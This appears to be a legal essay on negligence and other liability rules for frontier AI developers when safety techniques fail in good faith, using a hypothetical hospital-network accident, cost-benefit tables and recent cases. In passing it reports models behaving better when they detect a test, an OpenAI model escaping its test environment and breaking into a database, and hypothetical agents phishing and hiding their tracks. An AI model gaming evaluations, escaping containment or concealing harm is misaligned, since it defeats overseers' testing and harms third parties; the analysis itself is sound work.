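# Good-Faith Failure and Negligence in Liability for Advanced AI

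## How the law shifts losses, and four cases of a failed safety technique

Liability for advanced AI is the area of law that determines who pays when an AI system injures people or damages their property. The hardest cases are those in which the developer tried to make the system safe and failed. Frontier developers, the companies that train or release the most capable general-purpose AI models, use many safety techniques to keep a model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, testing it before release, filtering what users send it and monitoring what it does. None of these techniques works every time. A good-faith failure is harm that occurs even though the developer honestly tried to prevent it. The developer's honesty does not settle who pays, because a sincere company can still be careless and may release something dangerous even when it is careful. The outcome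 depends largely on which rule of liability a court applies.

### Tort law and the elements of a claim

A loss stays with the person who suffers it unless a legal rule moves it, and tort law is the main body of rules for doing so. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes a legally recognised harm to people or property. Many acts are both torts and crimes, but the textbook *Introduction to Tort Law* separates the two by who brings the case and what results. In tort, the victim sues, not the state, and the usual judgment is money to compensate for the loss. Tort also differs from contract, because tort duties do not rest on anyone's promise. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare calls contracts "the law of deals" and torts "the law of duties". This difference is important for AI because, as *Tort Law and Frontier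 AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out, a company owes its duty of care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who never accepted its terms of service.

In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case. How it applies to frontier models is still largely unsettled and has to be argued from older cases. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Courts have only begun to hear the first large group of lawsuits over general-purpose models. In October 2024, the American Law Institute (ALI), which publishes restatements of the common law that judges often follow, approved a project on civil liability for AI.

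A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The claimant, the person who sues, must normally prove all of them.

Duty is rarely in doubt when a careless act injures someone's body or property, but courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss, such as lost revenue. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions because of its developer's negligence and defrauds a consumer. Under existing doctrine, the consumer has no negligence claim because the developer had no duty to protect her from that kind of loss.

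Breach is a failure to take reasonable care, meaning the care that a sensible actor with the defendant's knowledge and role would have taken at the time. The main dispute in negligence is what reasonable care requires of a frontier developer.

Causation has two parts. The claimant must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, so a developer that carelessly skipped a test can defend itself if the test would have found nothing. She must also show that the link between breach and injury was direct enough, which typically means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated that sort of injury. Van der Merwe and his co-authors describe foreseeability as "somewhat nebulous and pliable", and note that judges sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable because liability for it seems unfair. A new type of AI failure therefore complicates causation as well as breach.

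Damage is a legally recognised injury. Compensatory damages are meant to return the claimant to the position she was in before it, and can cover pain and suffering as well as bills. In exceptional cases, courts may also award punitive damages to punish especially bad conduct.

### Four rules for the same loss

Negligence law shifts the loss to the developer only if the developer failed to take reasonable care. Courts weigh the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the possible harm and the burden of adequate safeguards, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). An honest belief that the precautions were good enough is no defence if a reasonable developer would have taken more. Some risk remains even after every reasonable precaution, and when this residual risk causes an accident, the victims bear the loss.

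Liability for defective products depends on the product, not the maker's conduct. The claimant must prove that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it fails to meet the safety standard set by law. Lawyers often call this liability strict, but van der Merwe and his co-authors think it is more accurately described as a mixture, in which some tests come close to negligence and the balance varies by state. Ramakrishnan notes that no American state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product. The European Union's new product liability directive does count software as a product, but it keeps a development-risk defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge available.

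Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities requires neither carelessness nor a defect. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from a dynamite blast, where the owner or blaster pays even after taking reasonable precautions. The category covers uncommon activities that stay highly risky no matter how carefully people do them. Van der Merwe and his co-authors think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but they add that courts are reluctant to lengthen the list and typically refuse to apply the rule to dangerous objects that have left the maker's control. It is less clear how that second limit would apply to a model that customers can reach only through the developer's servers, since such a model arguably never leaves the developer's control.

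A legislature can override all of this by statute. One way is a safe harbour, which shields those who meet stated conditions from some or all liability. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls this the carrot because developers gain immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. The stick is ordinary tort suits, and the net is no-fault compensation schemes. One Californian bill, SB 813, proposed a shield for developers who comply with standards set by third parties. Without such a law, complying with regulation is usually necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. Full immunity leaves losses with victims who could otherwise have proved fault, unless the legislature also gives them another source of compensation.

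### How developers train and test a model

A model is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights, which start out more or less random. In pre-training, a learning algorithm gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. After many repetitions, the model predicts text well but can do nothing else. Post-training makes it useful. The developer may fine-tune it on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to favour those that scored highly. Much safety training uses the same methods, with examples and scores that favour refusing dangerous requests. Finally, the developer can add software, called scaffolding, that gives the model a memory, a web browser or control of a computer.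 The result is an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision.

Engineers don't write the rules that a finished model follows. In a traditional program, someone can look for the faulty line, but a modern model's weights are largely opaque even to the people who trained it. Developers therefore depend on testing. They alternate between training and testing, run the model through collections of harmful requests, and have specialists attack it to find failures, which is called red-teaming. They keep monitoring the model after release. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) observes that these evaluations are the primary evidence for the industry's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to release.

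*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists three conditions for drawing conclusions about real use from test results. The test must include enough trials, its inputs must resemble those of real use, and the model must pass because of a lasting property rather than a skill at passing tests.

A safety test can have too few trials to rule out rare harms. If a model's true rate of harmful answers were 1 in 100, it would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of passing all 520 prompts in a benchmark the size of AdvBench, a public test set of harmful prompts. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance would be about 59 per cent. Kaur compares the hypothesis that the harm rate is p with the hypothesis that it is half of p. A clean result on n independent prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by ((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ. For a rate of 1 in 100 and 520 prompts,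 this factor is about 0.07, so someone who began at even odds would now give the higher rate a probability of about 7 per cent. For 1 in 1,000, the factor is 0.77, and the probability falls only to about 44 per cent. Even 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds if the harm is rarer than about 1 in 70,000, and a widely used agent may well take more than 100,000 actions.

Skilled red-teaming does much better than a fixed list. In Kaur's illustration, an attack succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. One failed attempt at that attack yields as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts do for a 1-in-1,000 harm. One reproduced failure is strong evidence that a model can fail in that way, but a clean record is almost no evidence that it cannot, and this asymmetry will matter for liability.

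Testing with more prompts would not help if the test differs in kind from real use. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) argues that developers cannot certify a whole system as safe after testing only the bare model through its direct interface, which is a serious limitation for agents. Models may also detect that they are being tested, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that this has become more common. In a small experiment that peralice (2026) describes as tentative in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1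 (57 against 53 per cent).

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models at OpenAI and found that all of them did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation did, and correct and false descriptions of that purpose shifted the results in opposite directions. Tests can therefore overstate or understate a model's safety, so a developer cannot assume that the error leaves a margin of safety. In court, a clean test record is likely to be better evidence that the developer took care than that the model was safe.

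### Four versions of one accident

The rules are easiest to compare on a single set of hypothetical facts. A developer's AI agent, while maintaining software for a client, disables a hospital network. The failure injures patients who never dealt with the developer and causes $2 billion in losses. The developer had applied safety techniques to the model, but they did not prevent the accident. No hacker or malicious user took part, so no one else's wrongdoing came between the model's actions and the harm. Van der Merwe and his co-authors use the term autonomous misbehaviour for a similar situation, in which a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. Real events have come close to this, including the July 2026 intrusion in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into another company's database.

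The client could have bargained with the developer over who would bear which risks, and a contract can sometimes limit liability between them, but the patients had no chance to bargain. The $2 billion probably includes more than one kind of loss. Bodily injury fits easily within negligence, but a hospital's lost revenue may not. Some developers might also be unable to pay that much, even if a court ordered them to.

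Four versions of the accident differ in what people knew beforehand and in what the developer did about it.

- Case 1: nobody, inside the company or outside it, had known that this type of failure was possible.
- Case 2: researchers had documented the type of failure, but no existing test could find it in this model.
- Case 3: an affordable test would have found the failure, and the developer did not run it.
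- Case 4: the developer ran the test, found the failure and released the model anyway, in silence.

Cases 1 and 2 are the candidates for good-faith failure. The developer in Case 1 had no particular reason to worry about this failure, while the developer in Case 2 had a reason to worry but no way to check, perhaps because the failure was too rare to appear in any feasible number of trials or because the model might behave differently under test. The Case 2 developer could still have delayed the release or given the agent less power over its client's systems. Whether reasonable care required either step is a separate question from whether the developer tested properly.

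The developer in Case 3 may also have acted in good faith if it honestly thought the test was unnecessary, which is why good faith has to be kept distinct from reasonable care. Case 4 may involve recklessness, the conscious disregard of a known and substantial risk, which could lead to punitive damages.

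## What reasonable care asks of a frontier developer

### Honest effort and the objective standard

An English court distinguished honest effort from reasonable care in 1837. In Vaughan v Menlove, a farmer stacked hay close to his neighbour's cottages. Over about five weeks, people warned him that the stack could catch fire by itself. He said he would "chance it", though he did build a chimney through the middle of the stack as a precaution. The hay caught fire anyway and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, and that it was only his misfortune not to be cleverer. The judges rejected this. Chief Justice Tindal said that if each person's own judgment set the standard, liability would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". The farmer owed the care that a person of ordinary prudence would have taken.

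In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), the defendant built a chimney through his hayrick to reduce the risk of fire, so his failure was in good faith, but the court still judged him by what a prudent person would have done. American courts apply the same objective standard today, and *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) works out what it would mean for people who build models. An unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert would both have to know what a reasonably prudent AI modeller knows, so neither could plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, but neither would have to adopt new research that is not yet well established in practice.

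The standard can also rise with what a defendant actually knows. If a frontier developer learns from its own experiments that a model tends to delete backups, the developer has to act on that knowledge, even if no outsider could have known. Good faith still matters for recklessness and punitive damages, which depend on the developer's state of mind.

Reasonable care allows a developer to take some risks, including releasing a model that might cause harm. Fathom, an AI policy group, gives the example of driving at night, which is inherently risky but not necessarily negligent, while speeding at night on a winding residential road could well be. The claimant has to show that the risk was unreasonable, which depends on what the developer could foresee and how burdensome further precautions would have been.

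### What has to be foreseeable

When lawyers argue about foreseeability, they mostly argue over how to describe the harm. Almost any accident is unforeseeable if described in enough detail, and foreseeable if described as vaguely as "something might go wrong". Courts usually ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the general type of harm, and do not require anyone to have foreseen the exact mechanism.

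The best-known illustration is Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963). Workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the vapour exploded and burned him badly. The House of Lords found liability because it was foreseeable that a child would burn himself on a paraffin lamp, even though the explosion was not. A year later, in Doughty v Turner Manufacturing, the Court of Appeal found no liability when a cover fell into a vat of very hot liquid and an unknown chemical reaction threw the liquid over a worker. A splash was foreseeable, but the judges treated the eruption as a different kind of accident. The two cases are hard to reconcile, and a developer's lawyers would cite Doughty.

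For AI, the broader description seems likely to prevail. Choi thinks it is a weak defence for a developer to argue that its model's behaviour was too unpredictable to foresee, because the developer is then responsible for releasing a volatile system without proper controls. Mark Geistfeld, the law professor who leads the American Law Institute's project on AI liability, took a similar view in a 2026 podcast interview, Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*. He said that developers can foresee general patterns in how a model will perform, and that their safety obligations cover those general categories of risk even if nobody can predict how a particular case will unfold. His example is a diagnostic model trained only on white men, which will predictably do worse on everyone else. He accepts that some emergent behaviour will be truly unforeseeable, and adds that the same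 is true of human behaviour.

Developers have a better argument when a human wrongdoer directly causes the harm. A woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what he planned. That reply describes the harm narrowly, as one man's plan, while a claimant would describe it as violence by users whom a chatbot encourages, which is much easier to foresee. The hospital accident involved no human wrongdoer, so the developer could not use this argument.

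### Weighing a precaution against the harm it prevents

The law limits how much someone must do to prevent a danger they foresee. The usual way to express this limit comes from United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo after its attendant had been away for 21 hours. To decide whether someone should have been aboard, Judge Learned Hand compared the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

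P has to be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm, because few precautions remove a risk entirely. Suppose that without testing, the developer's agent has a 1 per cent chance of causing the $2 billion hospital loss. Two tests are available, and the second is useful only after the first.

| | Cost | Chance of the loss afterwards | Expected loss afterwards | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
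| No test | none | 1% | $20 million | none |
| First test | $10 million | 0.4% | $8 million | $12 million |
| Second test | $10 million | 0.2% | $4 million | $4 million |

The first test costs $10 million and reduces expected loss by $12 million, so omitting it is negligent. The second costs the same but reduces expected loss by only $4 million, so a developer may reasonably skip it. After the first test, an average of $8 million in expected loss remains per release, which the victims bear under a negligence rule. In the one release out of 250 that goes wrong, the hospital and its patients would bear the whole $2 billion loss, and the developer would owe them nothing.

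Precautions have to be weighed one at a time. Together, the two tests cost $20 million and save $16 million, so a developer that compared only the totals would conclude that doing no testing was reasonable. A claimant avoids this by naming the precaution the developer left out, which is how negligence cases normally proceed.

Small changes in the inputs can also change the answer. At these prices, a test is worth running only if it cuts the chance of disaster by at least 0.5 percentage points, and the first test cuts it by 0.6. If the best estimate available at the time had been 0.45 percentage points, the expected saving would have been $9 million, less than the test's cost, and skipping the test would have been reasonable. Developers rarely know such probabilities that precisely, because they can learn little about rare failures from a clean test record.

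The size of L is also open to argument, since the hospital's lost revenue may not count. If a court counted only the $1 billion from injury and physical damage, the first test would save $6 million, and the developer would not have been negligent to skip it.

The burden of precaution, B, includes both the price of a test and what people lose if a useful system arrives later or works less well. Ramakrishnan sees it as an advantage of negligence that it accounts for such benefits to outsiders better than rival rules do. Geistfeld makes a related point about medicine, that liability could leave the world less safe if it discourages developers from building safer technology. But a developer will tend to describe every delay as a loss to humanity, and a court would need some evidence for that.

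Juries seldom do this arithmetic. In most trials they hear a description of the reasonable person and decide whether the defendant met that standard. Fathom worries about a juror who has to decide, ten years later, whether a company chose sensibly among tests in a young and messy field. Hindsight is a danger because, after an accident, the test the company didn't run looks obvious. The law requires the jury to judge the developer on what was known at the time, and it relies on expert witnesses to explain what that was.

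### Custom in an industry of a few firms

Industry practice is evidence of reasonable care, since it suggests what is practical and what experienced people think worthwhile. A developer accused of skipping a test will often reply that nobody else runs it either, but this does not prove that the developer took reasonable care, because a whole industry can be careless. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off the Atlantic coast. Working radio receivers would have picked up the storm warnings, but most tug owners did not supply receivers. Learned Hand still held the tugs unseaworthy, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

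This matters more when the industry is small. Ramakrishnan describes a frontier dominated by a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A custom among five competitors may reflect one decision that the other four copied, or a shared wish to release quickly, rather than the many independent judgments behind a custom among thousands of doctors. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, adds that a company as large as OpenAI essentially sets its own industry standard and so will probably always meet it, while smaller developers may not be able to afford the same measures.

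Some scholars would nevertheless give custom more weight, as the law does for doctors and lawyers. Under a professional standard, a jury may decide only whether the defendant departed from the field's customary practices, not whether those practices were reasonable. If a profession has several schools of thought, following a minority school is enough to meet the standard. Choi suggests in his essay on negligence that a professional standard might suit AI, because practices are changing quickly and experts disagree. It would also force experts to testify about what the customs are, and it would still catch obviously unacceptable conduct.

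Choi is more hesitant in his longer article, *AI Malpractice* (2024). He reserves the professional standard for work that depends on subjective judgment, carries a serious risk of bad outcomes, and provides a service society cannot do without. He doubts that AI meets the last condition, so he expects scarcer AI services to do less harm than scarcer medical care. He therefore favours strict liability in the short term. Later, as AI becomes part of ordinary life, he would apply the professional standard where experts have to use discretion, and ordinary reasonable care where they can agree on a baseline. His reason for starting with strict liability weakens as hospitals and other essential services come to depend on AI agents.

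Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham University goes further in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposing to make AI engineering a profession with educational requirements, licences and codes of conduct, backed by malpractice liability. This would address the main weakness of a professional standard for AI, which is that there is no profession yet. Independent bodies can discipline doctors who cut corners, even when their employers want them to, but engineers at frontier developers face pressure from managers and release dates without any such body to counter it.

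A stricter standard would hold every developer to the best practice that any of them uses. If one company tested its agents for sabotage, the rest would have to do the same or pay for the harm from any sabotage the test would have caught, so the five could no longer lag together. But one developer's practice may be wasteful or suit only its own models, and the second test in the hospital example would become compulsory as soon as one cautious company ran it.

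The ordinary rule seems best for an industry with so few firms. A rival's practice shows that a precaution is feasible and roughly what it costs, which is often the hardest thing for a claimant to prove. The developer can then try to show that the precaution was not worth the money. A customary standard would prevent that inquiry where it is most needed, because the defendants are largely the ones who set the customs.

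### Published frameworks and state laws

A claimant can point to a rival's practice only if she can find out about it. Official guidance has not helped her much so far. The main American document is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. It is voluntary, and Choi finds it too vague to settle what care requires. In it, NIST lists broad aims such as safety, resilience and fairness, leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment", and acknowledges a lack of consensus on how to measure these aims. A developer could follow all of it and still not know whether reasonable care requires spending $10 million on a particular test.

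California and New York instead require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, what it does about them, and how it takes account of national and international standards, so guidance like NIST's has an indirect legal role. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

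Neither law gives injured people a new claim for damages or specifies how much care is enough, so both affect negligence suits mainly through the evidence they create. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have imposed a statutory duty of reasonable care, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

A published framework can show which risks a company had in mind, and the company will find it hard to call a risk unforeseeable after describing it publicly. The framework also shows which precautions the company thought feasible. American courts generally admit a defendant's own safety rules as evidence, but breaking them is not negligence in itself, partly because treating a breach as negligence would punish companies for setting themselves high standards. If a developer promises a test in its framework and then skips it, a jury is unlikely to believe the test was impractical.

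Other developers' frameworks are useful in the same way. Geistfeld thinks this is one of the most important ways tort law and regulation can support each other. The public normally learns what happens inside a company only through litigation. If companies disclose what they are trying, courts can build the better practices into the standard of care, and he hopes this will encourage a race to the top. The incident reports could also affect liability, because California is to publish anonymised summaries of them each year. Once a summary describes a failure, that failure is known to be possible, and the next developer to suffer it would be in Case 2 rather than Case 1.

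Violating these laws may not prove that a developer was negligent. In American law, breaching a safety statute can count as negligence in itself (negligence per se) if the legislature wrote the statute to prevent that kind of accident. This rule works well for speed limits but badly for a duty to publish a document, because a missing document rarely causes the injury. Compliance is not a complete defence either, though Choi expects that following official standards would be persuasive evidence of reasonable care.

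### What courts have decided so far

Walters v. OpenAI, which a Georgia trial court decided in May 2025, is the ruling closest to the question of good-faith failure. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the output falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist suspected an error and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. Walters sued for defamation, which in Georgia requires at least negligence. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would sometimes make things up.

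Judge Tracie Cason rejected this theory. In her order, quoted on Goldman's blog, she wrote that it would make OpenAI liable for every mistake its language model made, "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors," which would amount to strict liability. Knowing that a product sometimes fails is therefore not negligence in itself; negligence depends on what the developer did about it. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done or of how OpenAI fell short, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. The ABA Journal reported that the judge also gave weight to OpenAI's steps to warn users.

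Walters is a weak precedent, though developers will cite it often. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) identifies three independent grounds for the result: OpenAI was not at fault, no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the output as fact, and Walters had suffered no damage. Walters did not try to rebut OpenAI's expert. The standard of care was also unusual. Under defamation law, the test was what a publisher with the skill typical of the profession would do, which is close to the customary standard for doctors. In an ordinary injury case, the claimant could argue that even the industry leader was too careless. The judge also did not decide whether releasing a particular dangerous model could ever be negligent.

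A Chinese court reached a similar result in a case that came to public attention in January 2026. A user asked a chatbot about a university and received false information about its campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the company for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI system is not a legal person and that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company. The court also treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove fault.

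The Hangzhou court said the provider had a strict duty to screen out illegal content. For ordinary inaccuracies, the provider only had to warn users clearly about the system's limits and use generally accepted technical methods to make answers more reliable. The court found that it had done both, and that the user had not proved any loss. The standard for inaccuracies is close to industry custom, and a court that applied The T.J. Hooper could require more.

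In both cases, a warning mattered so much because a person read the false statement and could check it. The hospital patients had no statement to check and no way to protect themselves. A disclaimer might lead the client to supervise the agent more closely, but it would do little for the developer's defence if the agent's purpose was to work with little supervision.

Lawsuits over suicides will test what reasonable care requires when the harm is grave. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI* describes the argument that ChatGPT already refused some requests automatically, including some that would infringe copyright, and that OpenAI could shut down conversations that crossed danger thresholds. This argument fits Hand's formula well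 because, if the precaution already existed, the burden of using it here was small and the harm it might have prevented was a death.

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing the death and blamed what it called misuse and unforeseeable use of ChatGPT. It said that the boy had been at risk for years, that he had evaded ChatGPT's safeguards and broken terms that barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Those messages show that a safety technique was working, but also that the system had repeatedly detected the danger, which makes it harder to call the danger unforeseeable. A jury would have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have done more than repeat the advice.

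The Raine family's suit is no longer unusual. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI on 1 December. The National Law Review reports that plaintiffs in the coordinated proceeding accuse the company of rushing ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing, an allegation of breach. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that in autumn 2026 the families were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible. In a separate case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida has allowed a negligence claim to proceed, but the judge ruled only on the plaintiff's allegations, before she had to prove them.

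### The American Law Institute's project

Courts may get some help from the American Law Institute. Its AI project will produce "principles" rather than a restatement because there are too few decisions to restate, and Geistfeld describes the work as applying existing doctrine to new facts. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the project covers bodily injury and property damage and leaves defamation and privacy to other projects. It would largely cover the hospital accident but not a case like Walters.

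One of the opening sections, as Geistfeld summarised it, applies the duty of reasonable care to anyone who "distributes, provides, or releases an AI model or system". What the duty requires would depend on a company's place in the supply chain. The original developer is responsible for the initial training data because only it can choose that data. A business that fine-tunes the model is responsible for the data it adds, and whoever runs the finished system is responsible for monitoring it. In the hospital accident, the developer supplied the agent itself, so it probably could not shift much of the blame to a company further down the chain.

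Geistfeld also suggested a standard under which courts would judge the agent's conduct instead of the developer's. Where AI agents replace human labour and deal with people in a shared setting, such as online finance, a court might compare the agent's behaviour with that of a reasonable human, without anyone having to explain what happened inside the model. He presented this as plausible, subject to qualification. The change would be large, because a developer whose testing was faultless could still be liable if its agent behaved as no reasonable human would.

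The project is at an early stage. When Geistfeld spoke, he and Ramakrishnan were finishing the first set of materials for a meeting in late June 2026, and the advisers had responded "lukewarmly" to their first attempt to separate products from services. There are about 60 advisers, and the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI among them, along with judges, academics and lawyers who represent injured people. The Institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026) records no vote on the AI project at the May annual meeting. The Institute scheduled another advisers' meeting, on a preliminary draft, for 30 October. Its Council and then its members must approve any text before it becomes official. Geistfeld expects the project to take about a decade, although courts sometimes cite drafts much earlier.

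English law is at a similar point. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, consulted until February 2026 on a draft statement about liability for AI harms. Its analysis starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, so the search for fault has to begin with a person or a company, as it did in Hangzhou.

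### Reasonable care in the four cases

The developer in Case 1 will probably win, since it could not have tested for a failure nobody had thought of. But the claimants would describe the danger more broadly, as an agent with wide permissions damaging the system it maintains, and that danger was foreseeable even if the way it happened was new. Precautions such as backups, limits on what the agent may switch off, and human approval for drastic steps guard against that whole category of danger. If the developer left out an easy one that would have saved the hospital, it may still have been negligent.

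Case 2 is harder for the developer, because researchers had documented the failure. No test could have found it, so the claimants would point to other precautions the developer could have taken. Suppose that requiring human approval before the agent disabled any network would have cost $3 million and cut the chance of the accident from 1 per cent to 0.7 per cent. That would have reduced the expected harm by $6 million, twice the cost of the precaution, so omitting it was a breach. If the developer had already taken every such precaution that was worth its cost, the patients bear the loss, unless the release itself was negligent.

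Case 3 corresponds to the first test in the table and is a clear breach under the ordinary standard. The developer's sincere belief that the test was unnecessary does not excuse it, just as the farmer's judgment did not excuse him. The choice of standard matters most in this case. If no other developer ran the test, a professional standard based on custom would probably excuse this developer, but a court following The T.J. Hooper could find all of them careless. Under a standard of best available practice, the outcome would depend on whether at least one rival ran the test.

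The developer in Case 4 had run the test, so it knew much more than that models sometimes fail. It should have raised its estimate of the risk as soon as it saw the result. If the estimated chance of the accident was now 10 per cent instead of 1, the expected loss was $200 million, and almost any repair, restriction or delay would have been worth its cost. The developer can draw little support from Walters, because OpenAI won that case on evidence that it had worked to reduce errors and had warned its users. The developer in Case 4 warned nobody, although telling the client would have cost almost nothing.

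## Whether releasing a model that cannot be made safe is itself negligent

Suppose the developer in Case 2 took every precaution that was worth its cost, but the agent still disabled the hospital network. Researchers had documented this type of failure, but no test could find it in this model. The patients' lawyers can then argue only that the developer should not have released the agent, or should have waited. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, expects courts to refuse to consider that argument, while Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, expects them to let juries decide it in many cases.

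### Weil's argument

In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil explains that to prove breach, claimants have to point to a specific precaution that the developer did not take and that would have prevented the injury. This is feasible if, say, Anthropic and Google DeepMind take some standard measure, Meta does not, and Meta's model then harms someone.

Weil attributes other failures to "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent" in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes. He concludes that a court would find no reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. In an example from *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025), a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks so well that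 a careful user would not notice. The victims would have to prove that some particular omitted step would have stopped the agent, and there may be no such step.

Weil expects that courts would not find a developer negligent just for releasing an agent it could have kept off the market. Negligence cases usually examine care level (how carefully someone does a risky thing) and not activity level (whether and how much they do it). If a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether he was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians or whether he could have driven a small car instead of an SUV. Weil expects courts to ask similarly whether an AI developer used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built a system of that general kind at all. A developer that used all the established techniques would then not be liable for negligence,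 however dangerous the release was. Weil would fill this gap with strict liability.

Weil has also made two concessions that narrow the argument. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, another podcast interview, he says that courts' narrow focus is "not part of the black letter doctrine", meaning the formally stated rules. Courts usually keep to that focus, but they could widen it without overturning any rule. He told AXRP that a developer that isn't confident in a system should wait, perhaps six months, for better tools for understanding what happens inside it. Waiting is a precaution that a claimant can say the developer should have taken, so the claim does not fail merely because science had no way to prevent the failure. The argument therefore depends on Weil's prediction that judges will treat waiting as a question of activity level and decline to consider it.

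### Ramakrishnan's reply

Ramakrishnan agrees that courts ignore some choices about activity. His example is a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles endanger pedestrians, but few judges would let a jury hold the driver liable for choosing them.

He does not think that releasing a model is the same sort of choice. A developer that releases a model despite a substantial residual risk could be described as releasing too much or as developing and releasing models carelessly, and he finds the second description more natural. In the hospital accident, one could say that the developer should not have released the agent in March, which sounds like a complaint about activity, or that it should have kept working on the agent until September, which sounds like a complaint about care. Both criticise the same decision, so choosing a label cannot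 settle the case.

Ramakrishnan also argues that the label would not matter even if it were clear. A court can find that someone breached the duty of care by choosing an activity that nobody can carry out without unreasonable risk to others. The jury is also unlikely to hear about the distinction. Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation, so a juror who thinks a careful company would have waited can find negligence.

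He uses social norms to explain the driving cases. People accept the ordinary risks of driving, including those of some pointless trips, but they have not accepted that a company may release a potentially dangerous model on the grounds that the harm would be hard to predict. That seems right for now, but the norm may not last. If agents come to maintain most hospital networks, jurors may think of the agents' occasional failures much as they think of traffic accidents.

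### A diet drug and a cricket ground

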